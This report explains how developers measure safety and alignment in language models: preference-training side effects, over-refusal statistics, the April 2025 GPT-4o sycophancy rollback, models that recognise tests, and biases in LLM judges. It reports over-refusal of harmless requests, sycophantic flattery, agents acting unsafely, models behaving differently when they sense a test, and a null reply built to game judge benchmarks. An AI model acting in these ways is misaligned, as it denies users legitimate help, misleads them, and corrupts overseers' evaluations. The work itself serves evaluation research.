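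Filtering kept only about 19 pairs. The researchers got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the data, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. A developer would have to measure refusals to find a safe cut-off. In general chat, a strict filter can also discard useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and got better benchmark scores by keeping 90% of the pairs than by keeping 50%.

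Responses from other models are not always better, despite the success of the human-labelled pairs. *More is Less* (2025) compared ways of building pairs for safety training and found that models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) best when they learned from their own responses. When the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model itself, the loss fell quickly but safety was poor. The model may have learned to recognise which model wrote each response. In Razin and colleagues' human-labelled pairs, other models wrote both responses, so authorship was less of a clue to which one was chosen. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer gets a clear contrast without this clue, by using a system prompt to make the model write its own refusal, which becomes the chosen response.

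Other remedies change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the initial model. *C2-DPO* (2025) instead limits how much the pair's combined probability can change. Both address the fall in the chosen response's probability, but neither controls which other responses become more probable. There is also little evidence that new losses are better overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

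### The chosen response's reward in a tool-using agent

Displacement can also damage a model's ability to complete tasks. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests with tools, such as a function that cancels a reservation. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found where they diverged. Tang then used the successful attempt's next action as the chosen response and the failed attempt's as the rejected one, which gave 161 pairs.

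Tang then ran DPO in 16 configurations and tested the resulting agents on 375 tasks. The paper gives details for three of them:

| Steps | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Highest overall score |
| 150 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | $8\times10^{-6}$ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

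A developer choosing by margin or accuracy would have picked the last configuration. Its chosen reward was negative, a warning sign that training had made the correct actions less probable. Across the 16 configurations, Tang found the sign of the chosen reward more informative than margin or accuracy. Checking it requires no extra computation, since the chosen reward is already part of the margin calculation.

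The sign of the chosen reward is still not a general test of quality. Zephyr's responses and the refusal rates of the models trained on filtered pairs both improved while the chosen responses lost probability. Such a fall is more likely to indicate wrong behavior in a tool-calling agent than in a model trained to refuse, because a tool call has few correct forms and a refusal can be worded in many ways. The two failed runs were also longer than the successful one, so the negative reward may only indicate too much training. Tang used one model and reports no error bars. Even the best configuration raised the average score only from 0.338 to 0.355, and of the airline and retail tasks whose scores changed, 40 improved and 25 got worse.

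### Harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful

Developers can detect harmful displacement directly by having the model respond to harmful requests. They should do this after any preference training, not only safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO to train two versions of a model on ordinary Chatbot Arena preferences. Their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points.

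Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe responses from 86% to 94% on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations. But on XSTest, which matches harmless requests with similarly worded harmful ones, the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse fell from 92% to 81%, a drop that testing only on harmful requests would have missed.

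A model's performance on one kind of request says little about its performance on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. With 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Individual models show how the two rates can combine:

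| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the classic over-refusal sets had become too easy and were close to saturated. It separately recorded requests that a provider's filter blocked, because those blocks provide no information about the model's own training.

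Over-refusal can remain a problem even when models saturate text benchmarks. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio-capable models on requests that only seem harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them. The study also found that many models struggled to avoid over-refusal while staying safe.

Developers also need to check whether a higher benchmark score means more refusals or fewer. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) introduces RefusalBench, which has 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A refusal lowers the score in 29 categories and raises it in three, which include suicide and self-harm. Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning mode and GPT-5 scored 11, so Hermes 4 refused less often. A developer can't conclude from these scores that either model is more harmless.

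### Judging the content of a response

A refusal label is too coarse to measure harm. A model can respond to a dangerous question with a useful warning, or it can decline and then give the dangerous information. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore sorted responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Their two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but differed considerably on which responses were harmful, so results on harm depend more on the choice of judge. Developers should have people check a sample of the harm results.

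Refusals also differ in quality. Anthropic found that its early policies answered anything sensitive with evasive advice to seek professional help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates responses from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a response that blocks even safe related requests or scolds the user), with a 2 for a partial refusal that offers a safe alternative. *DOG-DPO* (2026) instead counts each partial refusal as half a refusal, so over-refusal rates from different studies may not be comparable.

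Asking which of two responses is better doesn't replace judging whether they are harmful. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences with their separate safety ratings of the same answers. In 46% of about 5,200 votes, the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the other, and in 4% it scored lower. Most of the 46% were therefore ties, in which both answers may have been safe or both unsafe, and a win rate does not distinguish these cases.

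### Several samples and longer interactions

Users normally receive a random sample from the model, so a request that it refuses once may get a harmful answer the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt with a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt, or ten or more before deployment. Detecting rare failures takes even more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples per prompt and found failures in every model it tested, even at low temperatures, which make responses less random. Tests with one to three samples per prompt underestimated the risk.

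How developers combine a model's responses to the same request can change its measured refusal rate more than training does. A model with a 90% average refusal rate on a request refuses all of ten attempts only 35% of the time. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO to train models to refuse attacks that misuse their tools. Afterwards, their average refusal rate was 3.83 times their strict rate, which counts a request as refused only if the model refuses every attempt. The strict rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, because the attacker needs only one success.

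Tests with single requests also miss harm that develops over several turns. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gave agents realistic tasks with tools and examined the runs that reached a point where the agent could do harm. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unsafely in 49% of these runs and o3-mini in 73%, though newer models have since replaced both. Between 35% and 49% of the tasks failed before reaching such a point, often because the agent could not navigate a website or log in. Counting those failures as safe would make an incompetent agent look harmless. Rule-based checks of the environment's final state also caught leaked documents and other harm that the judge model had missed.

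### No harmful response in 300 samples

Suppose that a model gives no harmful response in 300 independent samples. If its true rate of harmful responses is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$:

| True rate | Chance of no harmful response in 300 samples |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A clean result would be surprising at a rate of 2% but quite ordinary at 0.5%. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for a small $p$ gives

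$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is 1% for 300 samples. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful responses. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 samples without a failure. If a model refused all of the roughly 65 test requests in the SORRY-Bench experiment, its true rate of non-refusal could still be about 4.5%.

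The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Ten responses to each of 30 requests also make 300, but they may provide much less information. If a model always answers 1% of requests harmfully and never the others, only the number of requests matters, and the chance of choosing 30 requests without a failure is 74%.

The bound also depends on the judge and the choice of requests. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful responses, the true rate could be 2% even when the judge flags none of 300 samples. The bound doesn't apply to users whose requests differ from those in the test, and people seeking harmful answers will deliberately look for such requests.

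Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a skilled red-teaming procedure can provide more evidence than a large benchmark if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In an invented example, a procedure gets a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark that distinguishes a harmful-response rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to reduce the odds as much. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Developers would therefore have to test a procedure on models whose safety they know before they could rely on its failures.

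## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a sycophantic model that passed its tests

A developer can examine thousands of generated responses and still miss a fault that none of its tests cover. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update did well in most checks before release but proved sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an outside account from July 2025, also applies the term to responses that exploit the quirks of human evaluators to look better than they are.

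OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account the company published just after the rollback.

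### The change in the reward

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum of the signals:

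$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's responses. It also used fresher data and changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user). OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably increased the sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

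Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still cause sycophancy when combined. In an invented example, a user describes a plan to invest all their savings in a doubtful business, and the original training favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.6 points. If each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.25 points towards flattery, the candid reply still leads by 0.35 points with any one change and by 0.10 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15, and reinforcement learning starts to make it more probable.

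OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of each change. The thumbs ratings are therefore a plausible but unproven cause. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

### Four kinds of check

All of OpenAI's checks before release used responses from the updated model. These checks included its "offline" evaluations, in which the prompts are fixed but the model writes its own answers.

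| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behaviour |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some found its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but they did not stop the release |
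| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The small group of users seemed to like the model |

None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could have found the gap by comparing the behaviours in that document with its list of tests, without looking at any responses.

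Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the update if OpenAI had only averaged its score with others. If one of 20 scores falls from 90 to 50, the average drops by only two points. Small gains on the other tests can hide that drop, so a property that matters by itself needs its own minimum score.

The safety evaluations mostly tested for harms such as helping malicious users or revealing forbidden information. Praising a user's unwise plan need not involve either. The questions about suicide and health were more relevant, but a model can answer a direct question about medication well and still applaud a user who says they have stopped taking theirs. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

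Expert testers came closest to finding the fault. They were experienced model designers who talked with the model freely, so they could notice problems nobody had listed in advance. However, none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and good metrics, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

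The testers' unease could have led to a more specific test. For example, a developer can show the model the same weak essay twice, presented once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the two assessments. If the model praises the essay more when it is presented as the user's, the problem affects the model's assessments as well as its tone.

### User approval in training and in testing

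In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version of a product and others the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. This is more realistic than a benchmark because real users ask their own questions. But OpenAI's A/B test counted thumbs ratings, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of feedback. If users reward flattery, training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its test results.

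In an invented example of the effect, the user describes a harmful plan or a false belief in 5% of conversations. The old model disagrees politely, and the new one agrees.

| Conversations | Share of total | Approval of old model | Approval of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful plans and false beliefs | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| **All** | **100%** | **79.0%** | **82.4%** |

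Approval rises by 3.4 points, and 1.5 of those come from conversations in which the new model does harm. A larger A/B test would measure this increase more precisely, but it would make the developer even more confident in the wrong conclusion. To find the fault, someone has to separate the harmful conversations from the rest or read the responses.

The problem is worse because users can rate a response before they know its consequences. A user may give a thumbs-up a minute after the model encourages them to quit their job and regret the decision a month later, but the rating stays positive. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

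Replacing users with paid annotators or a reward model does not necessarily help. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who linked models' tendency to adopt a user's view with human and reward-model judgements that favour agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers had similarly influenced both training and evaluation with their own preferences.

User ratings are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer can read the conversations that received one. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may give it because the answer was correct or because it was what they wanted to hear.

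### What OpenAI changed about its releases

OpenAI first promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, to revise its training and system prompts, and to let more users test models before release. In its second account, it announced that it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early and comment directly. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do, but they can describe a fault in a written comment, which they can't do with a thumbs rating.

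OpenAI's most important promise was to consider blocking a release over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. Without this rule, another test might have changed little, because OpenAI had released the April update despite a warning from its testers. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

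In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found problems with how the model stayed within its authorisation and told users about its work (Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Reuters). It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

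### Measuring sycophancy in generated conversations

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI published sycophancy results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model. It tested two versions, the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. In an offline evaluation, the models responded to fixed messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. For gpt-5-main, OpenAI also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests.

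| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change in prevalence in A/B tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

This A/B test could detect sycophancy, which the one in April could not, because OpenAI assessed the responses for sycophancy as well as observing what users liked. The results suggest a real improvement, but the card does not give the starting rate, so a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The card does not define the scale of the offline score either, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5% of responses were sycophantic.

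OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If it used the same scoring method for evaluation, the results may overstate the improvement, as with any reward used for both training and evaluation.

Later system cards cover a related problem, emotional reliance, more fully. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for it, one of the subjects still confined to research in April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy in its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. The closest test in those sections simulates long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with deliberately difficult users.

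In these simulations, each user message depends on what the model has just written, so a small concession can lead to a larger one. OpenAI checks every model response and reports the share that complies with its safety policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. But a model can overpraise a poor business plan without breaking any safety policy, so this result cannot replace a sycophancy score.

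Researchers have also made sycophancy tests longer. The FlipFlop test (2024) challenges a model's answer once and records whether the model abandons it, and SYCON-Bench (2025) uses conversations of five turns. *SPINE* (2026) continues for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's previous reply.

Length matters because even a small chance of giving in adds up. If a model had a 5% chance of abandoning a correct answer at each challenge, independently of the others, the results would be:

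| Number of challenges | Chance that the model has given in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 25 | 72% |

In real conversations, a model's response to one challenge depends on the challenges before it. A model that has resisted ten times may be firmly committed to its answer or close to giving in, and only a long test can show which.

A sycophancy test can also penalise good behaviour. If a user is upset because they believe a colleague is plotting against them, a good reply may acknowledge the distress without accepting the belief. *FIGS* scores acknowledging the distress and accepting the belief separately, so a model does not lose points for kindness. *FIGS* also describes SycoBench-600 (2026), which measures how selectively a model accepts corrections as well as how often it gives in to pressure. A model that never changed its answer would always resist pressure, but it would also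 reject every valid correction.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right property can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Recent models recognise tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

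| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who searched the transcripts only for remarks about being tested would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests, even though it recognised them almost four times as often.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier gave the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their answers.

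The evidence on whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews experiments in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

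Developers can check whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. For gpt-5-main, the offline sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the prevalence of sycophancy among real users fell by 69% to 75%. If the model had behaved well only in recognised tests, the improvement among real users should have been much smaller. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different conversations and possibly different scales.

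## Errors of the judge: win rates that do not measure quality

OpenAI's A/B test misled the company because users approved of flattery. Developers can't test every checkpoint on real users, so they usually have a language model judge the responses. The win rate then depends on the judge's errors as well as the responses. Adding prompts reduces sampling error but not the judge's errors. AlpacaEval 2 is a useful case because its designers found one such error, corrected for it and published the results.

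### How AlpacaEval 2 calculates a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The model under test generates one response to each of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people had asked an early chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, generates the baseline responses and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it receives the two responses in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

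According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the designers of the original AlpacaEval validated it against 20,000 human annotations. They knew that their judge favoured long responses but did not correct this, because people showed a similar bias on the same data. Developers then began competing on the benchmark, and their models exploited the judge's bias to a degree that would not have worked on people.

Dubois and colleagues measured the problem by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

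| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the researchers fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

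$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta_{\text{length}})}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models, and the last term allows for instructions that one of them handles unusually well. The middle term captures the effect of length. Its tanh function levels off, so a response three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gains little more than one that is two standard deviations longer. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the middle term to zero and average the resulting predictions.

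Suppose the quality and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge then prefers the model's response with probability 59%. Without the length term, the probability is 40%.

The length correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Many of the models that lost most were open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that some of their apparent progress came from longer answers. Length still had some influence after the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length its instructions asked for. The correction can also overcorrect, since some long answers are better because they contain more useful information.

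### A constant reply with a high win rate

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a win rate can depart from quality. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, they submitted a "null model", which returned the same text to every prompt and answered none of them. People would have given it a win rate of zero. A GPT-4 Turbo judge produced these results:

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified result before October 2024 |
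|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers designed the reply to mislead the judge, without using the benchmarks' prompts. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The length correction raised the misleading reply's win rate further, because it credited the reply for being short.

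Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident, but the result shows that a model can have a high win rate without even answering its users. A developer who read a few of the responses would notice this immediately.

Researchers have since moved to newer judges, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 for the second version of Arena-Hard. A newer judge may resist this reply but still have other weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which alters responses in ways that should not affect the verdict, and found that even strong judges had several biases.

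### Length and position in newer judges

Judges now differ widely in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs of responses in which one contained added filler. On its scale, zero is neutral and a positive score indicates a preference for the longer response. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges. For every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of pairs, since ordinary responses differ in much more than filler. The calculation may also matter. *Judging the Judges* maps each verdict back to the longer response. If a study swaps the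 order of the responses and omits this step, a real preference for length can cancel out. Developers can test their own judge by padding some responses with filler and checking whether its verdicts change.

The order of the responses also affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Position bias in the table is the distance from 50%, in percentage points. The other columns show how often the judge agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench's labelled comparisons, leaving out ties, and with labels for objective correctness on JudgeBench:

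| Judge | Position bias | Agreement with preferences | Agreement on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, prevents position bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't remove the errors. Suppose that a judge picks one position regardless of quality in a share $s$ of comparisons and judges the rest correctly. A true win rate of $W$ then becomes

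$$(1-s)\,W+\frac{s}{2}$$

Qwen 3 8B's bias corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.38, which would turn a true win rate of 70% into 62%. Repeating the test would not expose the bias, because the judge gives the same biased verdicts again. When Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges they checked, at 0.992.

### Style over substance

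The last two columns of the table show that a judge can match people's preferences without being able to tell which answer is right. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 look equally good on preferences, but Llama agreed with only 66% of the correctness labels. People's preferences partly reflect presentation, and a judge can learn to predict them from presentation alone.

The gap matters most for prompts that are hard to answer correctly. A policy that learns to sound more confident could raise its win rate with such a judge without solving more problems. The scores in the table may understate what the newer models can do, because Norman and colleagues turned off those models' reasoning to make the judges comparable.

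A correct verdict may have a poor justification. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' written explanations with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response that people preferred, its explanation missed their main reasons or was otherwise flawed in 26% of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck or because of some irrelevant detail. The percentages are estimates, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons.

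### Judges that favour their own answers

Dubois and colleagues also tried other judges in 2024, keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Mistral Large's win rate was 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% when Mistral Large judged itself. But Mistral Large also gave other models higher win rates. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 29%, compared with 19% and 17% from the other two judges. Self-preference therefore explains at most part of the higher win rate Mistral Large gave itself. All three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order.

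A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgements of the same responses. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similarly wrong answer from a comparable model.

Self-preference can persist even when judges aren't told which model wrote each answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a response as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the judge in either direction. Hiding names is easy, but it can't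 stop a judge from favouring text that resembles its own.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which this bias extended to models from the judge's own family and models that behaved like the judge. This is a particular concern after preference training, because a policy trained on one model's ratings, as Zephyr was on GPT-4's, may learn to write in ways that model rates highly. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, although models from different developers can share biases too.

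### Two trained models and four judges

The Alibaba study also shows how much a win rate can vary with the judge when the trained models stay the same. The researchers trained two reward models with 7 billion parameters, one on preference labels alone and the other on labels plus human critiques. They then used each to train a copy of the same policy by reinforcement learning. Four judges compared the two policies' responses on Arena-Hard 2.0:

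| Judge | Critique-trained version wins | Label-only version wins | Ties | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 17.3 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 5.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 points |

All four judges preferred the policy trained with human critiques, which is better evidence than any one of them could provide. But its lead was four times as large with Gemini 3 Pro as with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, where it was 5.5 points. If each judge compared 500 pairs, the margin of error on the smaller lead would be about 8.5 points, so a developer who had used only Qwen3-Max-Thinking could not have ruled out a tie. The same developer would have reported a clear success with Gemini 3 Pro alone.

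The average lead of 12.9 points is no more trustworthy than the separate results, because the experiment does not show which judge is closest to human preference. The researchers would have needed human judgments on some of these pairs to find out. Length is unlikely to explain the lead, since the winning policy wrote shorter responses.

### Human votes and the Llama 4 entry

Replacing the judge with people removes its errors but introduces others. Chatbot Arena's voters don't know which models they are comparing, but they can still favour a format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

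In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417, among the highest at the time. The score came from real votes, but for an experimental chat version that the public could not download. Meta released a different version. The platform, by then called LMArena, said publicly that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, revised its policies and added the released model, which ranked far lower.

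*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. It named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real site, submitting several variants also produced large gains.

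LMArena disputed the analysis. It invited all companies to submit more models and objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. The size of the simulated gain partly supports this objection. If ten identical models had scores with a standard error of 5 points, as in Frick and colleagues' experiment, the best would beat the average by only about 8 points. For a gain of 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which would require either very few votes or real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

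If voters really prefer one variant, choosing it is ordinary product testing. The score is misleading if the company then releases a different model, or if readers compare the score with that of a company that tested only one variant. Collecting new votes for the released version would correct for luck in the selection, but not for tuning the model to what voters notice in a brief comparison.

### From a reported 56% to a true 38%

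Developers can correct a win rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which comes from a 1978 formula that uses the results of an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

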